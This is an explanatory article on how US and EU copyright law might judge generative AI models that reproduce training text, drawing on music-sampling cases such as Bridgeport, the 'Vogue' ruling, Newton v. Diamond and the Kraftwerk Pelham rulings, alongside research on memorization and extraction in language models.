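# How much copying is too much when generative models reproduce training data

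## The copyright rules involved and how a model reproduces its training data

Generative AI models produce text, images, music or computer code after training on very large collections of existing works. Most of their output matches no single work in those collections, but some of it does, and copyright owners have sued over it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) puts the number of pending copyright lawsuits over generative AI at more than one hundred. Judges in many of these cases will have to decide how much reproduction a copyright owner must tolerate. The same question has a long history in music, where producers build new tracks from samples, which are pieces copied directly from existing sound recordings.

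Copying can range from a fraction of a second of music to an entire book. A company that claimed the rights to an older dance track, "Love Break", alleged that the producer Shep Pettibone had copied a 0.23-second horn burst from it for Madonna's "Vogue" (1990). The defendants never conceded this. The majority in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that even if Pettibone had copied the burst, it was too little to infringe. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta offers for download, and it generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages. The model reproduced little or nothing of most of the other books they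 tested.

### What copyright protects

Section 106 of the US Copyright Act gives the owner of a work several exclusive rights, including the rights to adapt, distribute, and publicly perform or display it. The most relevant here is the right to reproduce the work in copies or authorise someone else to do it. The Act defines a copy broadly, as a material object that holds the work in a stable form, by any method "now known or later developed", and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with a machine if necessary. An e-book on a hard disk is therefore a copy, even though people need a machine to read it.

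Copyright protects only expression, meaning the particular words, notes or images that an author chose. Section 102(b) of the Act leaves ideas, methods and discoveries free for everyone to use, and facts are also unprotected. Any novelist may write about an orphan who learns that he is a wizard and goes to a school of magic, but J. K. Rowling's paragraphs are protected. Similarly, if a newspaper article in the training data reports that a mayor has resigned, a model that reports the resignation in fresh words uses only a fact, while one that repeats four of the article's paragraphs reproduces expression. A model that recites all of *Pride and Prejudice* infringes nothing, because the novel is old enough to be in the public domain. Only protected expression counts in a copyright case, so the relevant amount can be far smaller than the number of matching words.

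Copying protected expression infringes only if the defendant took enough of it, which US courts decide with a test called substantial similarity. An altered or disguised copy can also infringe. Courts apply the test in different ways, none of which sets a numerical threshold. As Lemley and Cooper summarise the case law, judges in the western states combine an objective comparison of the two works with the response of an ordinary observer, while judges in New York have looked to how much the defendant took of what pleases the ears of lay listeners. Copying too slight for the law to treat as infringement, such as the copying of the horns in "Vogue", is called de minimis, and it has no numerical cutoff either.

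A defendant who did copy enough to infringe can still raise fair use, a US defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors:

- **Purpose:** why the defendant copied, whether for profit, and whether the use adds something new or merely replaces the original.
- **Nature of the work:** whether the original is creative, like a novel, or largely factual.
- **Amount taken:** how much of the original the defendant used, and how important a part, given the purpose.
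- **Market effect:** whether the copying costs the owner sales or licence income.

American courts consider the amount copied twice, first in deciding whether the defendant took enough to infringe, and again as one of the four fair use factors. A defendant who copied an entire work can lose on the first question and win on the second. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the federal appeals court in New York accepted Google's scanning of entire books as fair use, where Google used the scans for a searchable database and showed the public only short snippets. European Union law has no open-ended fair use defence and relies on a list of specific exceptions.

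### The two copyrights in a music track

A music track carries two copyrights. One covers the composition, meaning the music and any words, and its author is generally the composer, along with any lyricist. The other covers the sound recording, or "master". According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, its author is the performer, the producer who processes the sounds and fixes them in the final version, or both. Copyright in the recording is not a substitute for copyright in the composition, and different companies often own the two. According to Ohio State University Libraries, federal law has protected compositions since 1831 but recordings only since 1972. This is partly why the case law on sampling is comparatively young.

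The horns in "Love Break" show what each copyright covers. In the composition, the burst is a chord of four notes (E-flat, A, D and F) at a given place in the bar, however anyone plays it. In the recording, it is the sound that particular trombones and trumpets made in a particular session. A producer who copies the recording uses both works and may need permission from both owners. A producer who hires musicians to replay the chord, a practice called interpolation, uses only the composition. A novel has no counterpart to the sound recording, so rulings that depend on the special status of recordings need further argument before anyone can apply them to text.

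### How a language model learns and generates text

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) introduces the idea with a much smaller function that predicts a company's sales from its advertising budget: sales = 2 × advertising + 5,000. Software compares the function's predictions with past figures and adjusts the two numbers, say to 50 and 7,500, to improve the predictions. A modern language model has billions of weights, which start out random. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own index number.

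Training consists of guessing the next token and correcting the guess. The U.S. Copyright Office illustrates this with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". After "There are few", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training software then shifts the weights slightly to make "people", the word Austen wrote, more likely in that position. It repeats this for every token in the passage and then for an enormous number of other passages, perhaps including one by Lemony Snicket in which "There are few" leads to "sights sadder than a ruined book".

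The target at every training step is the author's exact next word. The model learns general English because the same weights have to work for all those passages, and no single continuation of "There are few" fits them all. But nothing in the procedure prevents the weights from fitting one passage very closely. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts that developers may want abstract patterns, but says training does not appear to be inherently limited to them. A passage that occurs many times in the training data is more likely to be fitted closely and reproduced than one that occurs once.

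To generate text, the software runs a prompt through the model's trained weights and gets a probability for each possible next token. After "once upon a", the most likely token will probably be "time" if the training data included fairy tales. A separate rule then picks a token, and the software adds it to the prompt and repeats the process. One rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt produces the same text every time, apart from small effects of hardware and settings. Many systems instead pick at random from the more likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities, so "Harry" might lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on the next.

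The choice between these rules greatly affects how often a passage comes out. Under random drawing, the probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Cooper and colleagues calculate that if each of fifty tokens has a probability of 90 per cent, the exact passage has a probability of about 0.5 per cent, so it would appear roughly once in two hundred attempts. At 50 per cent per token, it would appear about once in a quadrillion attempts. Under greedy decoding, the passage in the first case would appear every time, because the right token is the most likely at every step. Two experts testing the same weights could therefore report that the passage appears in 0.5 per cent of attempts and in 100 per cent, and both would be correct.

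A commercial chatbot is a model inside a larger system, which may include filters that block a copied passage before the user sees it. Some systems also fetch web pages while answering, and text they copy from those pages does not come from the model's weights. Models for images, video and sound work on the same general principles, although many image models learn to remove random noise from pictures instead of predicting tokens.

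### Three places where copying can occur

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*, divide the making and use of a generative model into eight stages and examine how copyright law applies at each. Three places matter for deciding how much copying is too much: the training dataset, the weights and the output.

Copying into the training dataset is the easiest kind to establish. Developers download works, clean the files and store them, normally copying each work whole. Books3, a dataset used by several model developers, contains nearly 200,000 books from pirated files. Because developers usually copy the entire work, the dispute is less about the amount than about the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market.

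The amount of a work stored in a model's weights can range from nothing to an entire book, and it differs between works within the same model. No one can identify which weights hold a particular chapter, so researchers have to infer what is stored from what the model outputs. Whether the law should treat this encoding as a copy is a separate question. It matters greatly to companies that publish their weights, because if the encoding is a copy, every download makes another one.

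The output is the closest counterpart to a released song that contains a sample. A court can compare the generated text with the original, but it has to consider how often a passage appears as well as how long it is. A paragraph that appears in every second answer may call for different treatment from one that appears in one in ten thousand answers.

Answering the question for one of these places does not settle it for the others. A court could find that a developer trained lawfully on a novel and still hold that a chatbot's output of three chapters infringes. It could also find that a model's weights contain a complete copy of the novel, even if filters block every sentence of it from the output. Cooper and colleagues expect courts to judge an output separately from the model and think a copied output is less likely to be fair use.

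### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

A model has **memorized** a training passage when its weights encode the passage closely enough that the model gives it unusually high probability. Lemley and Cooper compare memorization to a loaded die that lands on three 95 per cent of the time. The passage is in the weights from training onwards, even if no one ever prompts for it.

**Extraction** is deliberately prompting a model to make it output memorized training data, as in the *Harry Potter* experiment. **Regurgitation**, as Lemley and Cooper use the word, is the reproduction of training data in an output when nobody was trying to obtain it, for instance when a student asks a chatbot for help with an essay and receives two paragraphs of a newspaper article. *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) had earlier used the word more broadly, for any near-exact copy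 in an output, whatever the user intended, which makes extraction one form of regurgitation. Regurgitation figures from different authors may therefore count different things.

Extracting a long, distinctive passage word for word is good evidence that the model memorized it, because chance is not a serious explanation and the weights must have held the passage. Failing to extract a passage is much weaker evidence that the model did not memorize it. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, but when Lemley and Cooper prompted the model with the novel's opening sentences, it produced a new story about the same hero, with no near-verbatim text. A different prompt might still have produced some.

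A small group of authors brought much of this vocabulary into the legal debate. Cooper co-wrote the book experiment and both articles that define the terms, and the U.S. Copyright Office relies on one of those articles in its account of memorization. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of the lawsuits. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be, though this doesn't make the definitions wrong.

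Researchers study memorization mostly through extraction, so the published figures show much more about what determined researchers can get out of a model than about what ordinary users receive without asking for it. Lemley and Cooper describe the frequency of regurgitation as poorly understood, with only two partial studies in controlled settings.

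## When American courts treat a sample as too small to matter

The term "de minimis copying" comes from a Latin maxim that judges often translate as "the law does not concern itself with trifles". The rule that only substantial copying infringes goes back to the 1840s in American law, and judges have applied it to books, plays, photographs and written music. They disagree about whether it applies to sound recordings. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), the Sixth Circuit held that copying two seconds of a guitar recording infringed even if no listener could recognise it. The Ninth Circuit refused to follow that ruling in a 2016 case over the horns in "Vogue".

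### Denying infringement and excusing it

A defendant who argues that the copying was de minimis denies that any infringement took place. The plaintiff has to show that the copying was more than trivial, or the claim fails. Fair use, by contrast, excuses copying substantial enough to infringe, and the defendant has to raise and justify it.

The de minimis and fair use arguments can conflict. In *Newton v. Diamond* (2004), the Ninth Circuit illustrated this with *Fisher v. Dees* (1986), a case about "When Sonny Sniffs Glue", a parody of the 1950s standard "When Sunny Gets Blue". The parodist had copied six of the song's thirty-eight bars and kept close to its lyrics. The *Fisher* court rejected the de minimis argument because listeners would easily recognise the original, but it still found fair use because a parody has to remind listeners of its target. A producer who disguises a sample therefore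 strengthens the de minimis argument but may weaken a fair use argument that depends on commenting on the original.

Courts in the Ninth Circuit also take their definition of de minimis copying from *Fisher*. Copying is de minimis only if the average audience would not recognise it. This links the doctrine to substantial similarity, which also depends on the response of ordinary listeners or readers. The definition still leaves much room for disagreement, as a dispute over three notes showed.

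### Three notes from a flute piece

The jazz flutist James Newton composed "Choir" in 1978 and recorded it in 1981. He licensed the recording to ECM Records for $5,000 and kept the copyright in the composition. In 1992 the Beastie Boys, a hip-hop group, paid ECM a single fee of $1,000 to sample the recording but did not ask Newton for permission to use the composition. They took the first six seconds, in which Newton sings C, D-flat and C while holding a C on the flute. They looped this behind "Pass the Mic", where it occurs more than forty times across the song's various versions. Newton said they also lowered the pitch slightly.

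Since the group had licensed the recording, the judges had to disregard everything Newton contributed as a performer. His experts described his breath control, his glides between pitches and the way he brought out the flute's upper overtones, but they conceded that the score contained none of these. That left three sung notes over a held one. Two of the three judges considered how large and how important this sequence was within Newton's whole composition. It appears once in the score, and its six seconds make up about 2 per cent of the recorded piece. An expert for the Beastie Boys called it a common building block, and the majority thought Newton's experts had offered nothing to rebut this. They held that no reasonable juror could find infringement.

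The forty repetitions made no difference because the majority compared the sample only with Newton's work. Otherwise, a copier could take a large part of someone's work and escape liability by putting it in a much longer one. By the same logic, a long chatbot answer would not excuse the company for copying four paragraphs of a newspaper article in it.

In dissent, Judge Susan Graber accepted the test but thought a jury should apply it. The instruction to sing and play at once was in the score itself, and one of Newton's experts had found that combination of elements nowhere else in notated music. She pointed out that the opening melody of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony has only four notes. She and her colleagues disagreed about whether Newton's figure was distinctive, and counting notes or seconds could not have resolved that.

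### Two seconds of guitar

The guitar sample in *Bridgeport* came from "Get Off Your Ass and Jam", by George Clinton and the Funkadelics. The recording opens with a four-second solo riff in which the guitarist rapidly plays the three notes of a chord one after another. The makers of the rap song "100 Miles and Runnin'" copied two seconds of the riff, lowered the pitch and looped it to fill sixteen beats. The loop occurs in five places in the song, for about seven seconds each time by the trial judge's estimate. No Limit Films then used the song in the soundtrack of *I Got the Hook Up* (1998). An earlier agreement defeated the claim over the composition, so the appeal on sampling concerned only the recording, which Westbound Records claimed to own.

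The trial judge found that a jury could consider the riff original enough for protection. But after listening to both tracks, he ruled for the film company because he concluded that no reasonable juror, even one who knew Clinton's music, would recognise the source without being told. The Sixth Circuit judges said in a footnote that they would have agreed with him if his method had been right. They reversed his ruling because they thought that neither the size of the sample nor its recognisability mattered once a defendant admitted to digitally sampling a protected recording.

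A three-judge panel ruled for Westbound in September 2004, and in December the full court refused to rehear the case. The panel did agree to reconsider the sampling question, and in June 2005 it reached the same result with fuller reasons. In *The Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Controversial Sound Recording Opinion* (2005), the copyright scholar William Patry wondered whether the panel granted this limited rehearing in exchange for the full court's refusal. The full court has never decided the merits of the rule, although some accounts describe *Bridgeport* as its decision.

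The *Bridgeport* decision is also narrower than its reputation. The judges confined it to digital sampling of sound recordings and left compositions under the ordinary test. They did not decide whether copying a single note would infringe, but they observed that the Copyright Act defines a sound recording as the fixation of a "series" of sounds. They also left the trial judge free to consider fair use. The ruling does not remove the de minimis exception for novels, news articles or photographs, and the Ninth Circuit knew of no case outside the *Bridgeport* line that had removed it for any kind of work.

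### A quarter of a second of horns

The horn sound allegedly copied in "Vogue" was shorter than the guitar sample and much more heavily altered. According to the plaintiff, Shep Pettibone took one horn hit from 3 minutes 35 seconds into "Love Break" and filtered out the other instruments. He then raised the chord half a step, shortened it, lengthened its echo and laid other sounds over it. He made a double hit by duplicating the single one and shortening one of the duplicates. The hits occur five times in the radio version of "Vogue" and six times in another version, always among many other instruments.

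Graber, now writing for the majority, considered the two copyrights separately. For the composition, she compared the written notes, as in *Newton*. For the recording, she asked whether an average audience would recognise the way these particular musicians had played them. She concluded that an average audience would not recognise the copying in either case. The plaintiff's main expert, a trained musician listening for copied passages, first reported that Pettibone had sampled a single hit and a double hit, but changed his mind after hearing the separate studio tracks of "Vogue". The majority counted this against the plaintiff, reasoning that an average audience would do no better.

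The "Vogue" ruling does not fit neatly with *Newton*. In *Newton*, the number of times the sample appeared in the new song was irrelevant. In "Vogue", the majority weighed in the defendants' favour that the horns occur only a few times and are easy to miss. The rulings probably differ because they use one name for two measures. One is the share and importance of the passage in the original work, and the other is whether an audience would recognise it in the new one. The two measures often give the same result, but a famous one-second shout could be a tiny part of a song and still be instantly recognisable. For copied text, a judge would have to choose between these measures before the length of a passage could mean much.

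### Two readings of section 114(b)

The two courts disagreed mainly about section 114(b) of the Copyright Act (*Scope of exclusive rights in sound recordings*). It limits the owner's reproduction right to copies that "directly or indirectly recapture the actual sounds fixed in the recording", and the adaptation right to works in which those sounds are "rearranged, remixed, or otherwise altered in sequence or quality". Under the next sentence, the one in dispute, the owner's rights "do not extend" to a new recording that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds imitate the original.

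Both courts agree that a tribute band may imitate every detail of a recording without infringing the recording copyright, as long as its members play the sounds themselves. The question is whether a mostly new recording infringes that copyright if it contains one copied fragment.

| Point in dispute | Sixth Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the disputed sentence | It leaves imitations free and everything that contains copied sounds under the owner's control | It leaves imitations free and does not settle the status of other recordings |
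| The word "entirely", which Congress added in 1976 | A recording with a sample in it is not entirely independent, so it infringes | Such a recording gets no exemption, but that alone does not make it an infringement |
| No mention of trivial copying | A literal reading gives the owner the exclusive right to sample | Congress would not have abolished a rule more than a century old without mentioning it |
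| Legislative history | Little help, because nobody was sampling digitally in 1971 | The House report of 1976 requires copying of all or a substantial part of the sounds |

The majority in the "Vogue" case accused the Sixth Circuit of a logical error, because a rule that wholly independent recordings do not infringe does not imply that all other recordings do.

In dissent, Judge Barry Silverman made a version of the argument that avoids this error. He took the owner's exclusive right of reproduction from section 106 and used section 114(b) only to find the limit of that right, which does not cover independently made sounds. A sample is not independently made, so the owner still controls it, and neither section mentions an exception for small amounts. This argument is better than the Sixth Circuit's, but it doesn't easily explain why recordings should be treated differently from other works.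 Section 106 gives novelists and photographers the same exclusive right, also without mentioning small amounts, and judges apply the de minimis exception to their works anyway. The phrase "actual sounds" might distinguish recordings, but it already has the obvious purpose of separating copying from imitation.

The House report is the best evidence for the Ninth Circuit's reading. It describes infringement as reproducing "all or any substantial portion of the actual sounds" of a recording, which is hard to reconcile with a rule under which any sampled portion infringes. The Sixth Circuit set the legislative history aside because digital sampling did not exist in 1971. That reason is weak, because people could already copy short passages from records, and the Ninth Circuit had noted in *Newton* that disc jockeys in Jamaica were mixing segments of recordings in the 1960s. A judge who gives committee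 reports no weight could still prefer Silverman's reading.

The Sixth Circuit had invited Congress to change the law if its reading was wrong, and Silverman also argued that eleven years without a response was some evidence that the reading was right. The majority replied that congressional inaction carries almost no weight, particularly after a ruling by a single appeals court. Silverman's argument has since become weaker, because Congress has also left the "Vogue" ruling alone for ten years, and its inaction cannot be evidence for two conflicting rulings.

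### Policy arguments for and against a strict rule

The Sixth Circuit judges thought their reading would also work well in practice, first because it gave a clear rule: "Get a license or do not sample." The original complaint had nearly 500 counts against about 800 defendants, and the trial judge had split it into 476 separate actions. Under the ordinary test, he would have had to analyse a different sample from a different song in each. The judges said they were more concerned about the music industry's costs than the courts', because a licence would usually be cheaper than a lawsuit.

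A strict rule removes the argument over how much a producer copied, but the parties can still dispute whether anyone copied at all, as the experts did in the "Vogue" case. The Seventh Circuit's *Eddie Richardson v. Karim Kharbouch* (2025) shows the problem more clearly. At sixteen, Eddie Richardson made a hip-hop beat and put it online. Months later he heard what he believed was the same beat in a number one hit by Karim Kharbouch, who performs as French Montana. The judges agreed that the two beats seemed indistinguishable by ear. Richardson lost because he had registered only the recording and had no evidence that the producer had copied its sounds instead of replaying the music, so *Bridgeport* could not have helped him.

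The Sixth Circuit also expected the market to keep licence fees reasonable, since no producer would pay more for a sample than it would cost to replay the passage in a studio. This assumes that a replayed version is a good substitute. That may be true of a plain guitar chord, but it is less likely for Newton's playing, which his own experts considered highly individual. The judges acknowledged that replaying also requires permission from the composition's owner. Graber thought licence costs might shut out amateur musicians, though neither court had figures on this. The Sixth Circuit also answered the worry that its rule would stifle creativity by noting that federal copyright did not cover the many recordings made before 1972, though it recognised that state law might still protect them. Congress gave the owners of those recordings federal remedies in 2018.

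Another reason was that sampling is never accidental. A composer may write down a half-remembered tune believing it is new, but a producer who samples a record knows whose work it is. This makes a strict rule fairer to producers. However, deliberate copying does not show that the owner of the recording has lost anything, and the Beastie Boys' copying was just as deliberate. The argument is also weak against a chatbot user who receives a copied passage without asking for it.

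The last reason was that a sampler takes something physical. The judges argued that even a small sample must have value, because the producer chose to copy it, either to save money or to improve the new track. They called this "a physical taking rather than an intellectual one". The Ninth Circuit majority gave three answers:

- People can also cut a piece out of a photograph and paste it into another picture, and judges still apply the de minimis exception to photographs.
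- A real difference between recordings and other works would not prove that Congress had adopted a different rule for them.
- Copyright protects expression, and the cost of producing a work does not enlarge that protection. The Supreme Court established this in *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), a case about a telephone directory.

Silverman thought the *Feist* point irrelevant, since nobody denied that copyright could protect the recording. He compared unlicensed sampling to theft, where it is no defence to have taken only a little. That comparison assumes that the owner's rights extend to a fragment this small, which is what the court had to decide. His practical argument is stronger. The makers of "Vogue" wanted horns, and they got them without paying musicians or asking for a licence. The majority reasoned that if the public does not recognise the source, the copier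 has not benefited from the original artist's expression. But if a listener can enjoy a sound without knowing where it came from, recognisability is a poor measure of what the sampler gained, though it may still be a good measure of what the owner lost.

The majority answered all the policy arguments mainly by saying that they belonged before Congress. Cronin, commenting on *Bridgeport* in an online collection of music copyright cases, questioned whether a recording copyright should confer an absolute monopoly on one way of producing certain sounds. The industry had no single view. As the Sixth Circuit noted, a company that samples others' records today may have its own sampled tomorrow. One lawyer, Richard Busch, argued for the recording's owner in *Bridgeport* and for the defence in the "Vogue" case.

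### Samples that were large enough to infringe

Under the Sixth Circuit's rule, a producer who samples a recording without a licence has to rely mainly on fair use. The leading precedent is the Supreme Court's decision in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew asked for permission to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", and the publisher, Acuff-Rose, refused. The group released its version anyway, using the original's opening line and bass riff. Nobody disputed that the song would infringe unless it was fair use.

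The appeals court had ruled against 2 Live Crew, largely because the song was commercial. The Supreme Court reversed. The justices asked whether the new work added something with a further purpose or a different character, and held that commercial parody could qualify. They accepted that a parodist must take enough to make the target recognisable, and that this may include the most memorable part. But they sent the case back for further consideration of the repeated riff and possible harm to the market for ordinary rap versions, and the parties later settled.

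*Estate of Smith v. Cash Money Records* (2017) went further, because the new track was not a parody. In "Jimmy Smith Rap" (1982), the jazz organist Jimmy Smith declares that jazz is the only real music that will last. The rapper Drake opened "Pound Cake" (2013) with about 35 seconds of the track, edited so that the prediction covered all real music. As in *Newton*, the defendants had a licence for the recording but not for the composition. A federal judge in New York held that the edit turned a claim about the superiority of jazz into one about good music of any kind, and was fair use. The appeals court in New York agreed in 2020, in a short order that is not binding precedent.

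*Estate of Smith* may be less useful to producers since *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023). The Supreme Court held in that case that a new meaning or message is not enough by itself, especially when the copy serves much the same commercial purpose as the original. Courts could apply that reasoning to a song that samples another song. Parody has a stronger defense because the parodist needs the original to comment on it. Neither *Campbell* nor *Estate of Smith* decided whether fair use protects an unlicensed sample of a recording, because both claims concerned the composition.

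### Other courts and the position in 2026

Trial judges outside the Sixth Circuit's four states have mostly declined to follow *Bridgeport*. The law firm Venable (2016) gives the example of *Saregama India v. Mosley* (2009), in which a Florida judge refused to apply it to a one-second snippet. The Ninth Circuit cited that case and several others as evidence that a deep split existed before its own ruling. Two of those cases are somewhat weaker evidence, because a Louisiana judge had said only that it was "far from clear" that the rule should apply, and a New Jersey judge had stated the rule without discussing it. But a New York state court had expressly rejected *Bridgeport*, and the leading copyright treatise, *Nimmer on Copyright*, argues over several pages that it is wrong.

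Other appeals courts have avoided the question. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Batiste v. Lewis* (2020) that the owner of a recording must show actual sampling, and that similar sound is not enough. The Seventh Circuit held much the same in Richardson's case. It cited both *Bridgeport* and the "Vogue" ruling but expressly took no view on whether a slight sample infringes, since Richardson had not shown that there was a sample at all. Atilla-Aydın (2025), in *Same beat, different rights*, read the court's language as hinting that an owner must show more than the copying of any part, however small, but that is a lot to infer from an opinion that left the question open.

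The split still appears to stand in late 2026. The University of Cincinnati Law Review's *Tiny Takes, Big Consequences* treated it as unresolved in August 2025, and Musicologize's *VMG Salsoul, LLC v. Ciccone*, an online account of the "Vogue" case, reports that the Supreme Court had not settled it as of 2026. The same unrecognisable sample can therefore infringe in Nashville and be lawful in Los Angeles. A record company would prefer to sue in Tennessee, but can do so only if the court there has jurisdiction over the defendant. In the litigation that produced *Bridgeport*, the trial court dismissed 19 of the 476 actions for lack of jurisdiction over the defendants.

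## Recognisable copying and artistic purpose in European law

European courts worked out their rules on sampling mainly in one long dispute over a percussion sample. In 1977 the German electronic group Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall". Twenty years later the producers Moses Pelham and Martin Haas copied about two seconds of its rhythm without permission, slowed it down, shifted it against the beat and looped it under "Nur mir", a hip-hop song by Sabrina Setlur. Kraftwerk sued in 1999, relying on its rights as producer of the recording and as performer. A Hamburg court ruled for the group in 2004, and the case then went five times to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (the Federal Court), once to its Constitutional Court and twice to the Court of Justice of the European Union (the EU Court) (Klassen-Rock, *Metall auf Metall*, 2026).

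The German judges first asked whether Pelham had needed the sample. Germany then had a "free use" rule, which let an artist base an independent new work on an existing one without permission. The Federal Court held that copying even a scrap of a recording infringed, and that free use could not excuse this if a competent producer could have played the passage himself. In 2012 it decided that a producer in 1997 could have done so. In *Bridgeport*, the Sixth Circuit had also pointed to replaying as an alternative. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected the Federal Court's argument in 2016 and sent the case back. It did not accept that replaying a sound was an equal substitute for sampling in hip-hop, where using the original recording is part of the style.

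### The 2019 test for recordings

The Federal Court then asked the EU Court, which interprets EU law for national courts, how the law treats sampling. EU law gives the producer of a recording the right to authorise or prohibit its reproduction "in whole or in part". In July 2019, in a judgment known as *Pelham I*, the EU Court held that copying any part of a recording, however short, is in principle a reproduction and needs permission. The right protects the producer's investment, so it did not matter whether the two seconds of drumming were original. The court made one exception, for a sample that the artist uses "in a modified form unrecognisable to the ear". The CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), a press release on the later ruling, restates this exception.

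The judges made this exception because they thought a sample that listeners cannot recognise is not a reproduction in the ordinary sense of the word. Treating it as one would also let a record producer block a new work that did not reduce the old recording's earnings. The judges considered this unfair to artists, whose freedom the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. Neither reason depends on the sample's length, and a long sample that has been slowed and filtered may be harder to recognise than a short, unaltered one. German law sets some numerical limits for uploads to online platforms, but they had no bearing on Kraftwerk's claim.

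The three American samples show how this test compares with the two American rules. Suppose that in each case the owner of the recording had sued and the producer had no licence for it. (In reality, the Beastie Boys had licensed the flute recording.)

| Sample | Sixth Circuit | Ninth Circuit | EU Court, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six seconds of James Newton's flute, slightly lowered in pitch | Infringes | Probably infringes, because the playing is distinctive and easy to hear | Probably infringes, for the same reason |
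| Two seconds of guitar from "Get Off Your Ass and Jam", lowered and looped | Infringes | Probably lawful, because the trial judge thought no juror would recognise it | Probably lawful, if European judges heard it the same way |
| A quarter-second of horns in "Vogue", filtered, raised and layered | Probably infringes, though the court left single notes open | Lawful | Probably lawful |

The EU Court started much like the Sixth Circuit, by treating any copied part as an infringement, but its exception leads to the Ninth Circuit's result for all three samples. The European and Ninth Circuit tests could still give different results for a short sample that the producer did not alter. If a producer copied half a second of an ordinary snare drum exactly, an average audience would not know which record it came from, so the Ninth Circuit would probably call the copying de minimis. Read literally,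 the European exception covers only modified samples, so the unaltered snare would infringe.

*Pelham I* also left open which listener must be able to recognise the sample. The Ninth Circuit asks about an average audience, most of whom may never have heard the original. A test based on a listener who knows the record well would cover more samples, because that listener will recognise more. In IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche*, the copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati called the *Pelham I* standard puzzling and suggested that the 2026 ruling, which refers to a person familiar with the original, might help to explain it. The EU Court has not said that infringement also depends on whether such a person would recognise the sample.

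### Eleven words of a newspaper article

Novels and news articles have no equivalent of the producer's right in a recording. The leading EU ruling on short pieces of text is *Infopaq International v. Danske Dagblades Forening* (2009). Infopaq, a Danish media-monitoring company, scanned newspapers and searched them for its customers' keywords. For each match, its software stored and printed the keyword with the five words on either side. An association of Danish newspaper publishers argued that the company needed permission.

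The EU Court held that storing and printing an eleven-word extract can be a partial reproduction if the words express the author's own intellectual creation. Copyright does not protect single words, but authors create by choosing, ordering and combining them, and even part of a sentence can express that creativity. The Court left the Danish courts to decide whether particular extracts met this test.

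Infopaq's extracts were eleven words long, but eleven words is neither a minimum for protection nor a length at which infringement begins. "The mayor said on Tuesday that she would resign next month" has eleven words and would almost certainly fail the test, because any reporter might write it. If George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* were still in copyright, the last eleven words of its opening sentence, "bright cold day in April, and the clocks were striking thirteen", would have a far better chance of protection.

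The judges also considered the combined effect of many extracts. Software that saves the words around every hit may take several extracts from one article, and together these could reproduce long stretches of it. A chatbot that gives a user one short passage at a time could do the same. A judge who assessed each answer separately might find little to object to, even if the user ended up with most of the article.

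The *Infopaq* test is about what the copied words contribute, while the 2019 test for recordings is about what a listener can hear. Newton's three notes would be as difficult to judge under *Infopaq* as they were in California, where the judges disagreed over whether the notes were a common building block or a distinctive one. But the European tests may be converging. According to IPKat, the EU Court has also adopted the recognisability standard in *Mio/konektra*, a case about furniture designs. The question there was whether someone had recognisably copied the creative elements of a work, so both originality and recognition mattered.

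### What counts as a pastiche

Anyone familiar with "Metall auf Metall" could recognise it in "Nur mir", so Pelham needed an exception. In *Pelham I*, the EU Court had made that harder by finding the German free use rule contrary to EU law, as the law firm Heuking (2026) explains, and by interpreting the quotation exception narrowly. A person who quotes must intend to enter into a dialogue with the quoted work, for example to illustrate a claim, defend an opinion or compare ideas (Wolters Kluwer, *All you need is dialogue*). In 2020 the Federal Court held that the sample infringed.

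An EU directive of 2001 had allowed an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche, and Germany introduced one on 7 June 2021. The appeal court in Hamburg decided in April 2022 that the sample had been lawful as a pastiche since the exception took effect. Kraftwerk's founder Ralf Hütter appealed, and in 2023 the Federal Court asked the EU Court what a pastiche is.

The Grand Chamber, the larger panel that hears the EU Court's most important cases, answered on 14 April 2026 in *Pelham II*. A pastiche is a creation that:

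- evokes one or more existing works;
- is noticeably different from them;
- uses some of their characteristic elements that copyright protects;
- uses them to conduct an artistic or creative dialogue with the earlier works, which people must be able to recognise as a dialogue.

The dialogue can be an open imitation of the earlier work's style, a tribute to it, or humorous or critical engagement with it. The judges expressly accepted sampling as a way to conduct such a dialogue.

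The everyday meaning of "pastiche" gave the judges little help, because people use the word for several different things. Lacourt (2026), in *CJEU*, describes how they relied instead on the structure of the exception. Since the directive lists caricature, parody and pastiche separately, each must mean something different, so a pastiche need not be funny. Wolters Kluwer's commentary objects that if humorous engagement with a work can be a pastiche, then every parody seems to be one too, and it is hard to see what the separate exception for parody adds.

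A defendant does not have to prove an artistic intention. The EU Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Emiliou, had proposed that the imitation must be "intended to be recognised" as one. The judges chose an objective test, under which it is enough that a person familiar with the original can recognise the pastiche. Applying this test to a generative model's output does not require working out what the model or its user intended, but the output itself must still contain the dialogue with the original.

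The judges also refused to make pastiche a general exception for creative reuse, and they excluded concealed imitation and plagiarism. A sampler can therefore avoid liability by altering the sample until it is unrecognisable, so that it is not a reproduction, or by using the source openly and engaging with it. A sample is hardest to defend when only a close listener can identify it and the track shows no sign of referring to the source. American samplers face a similar choice between a de minimis defence and fair use.

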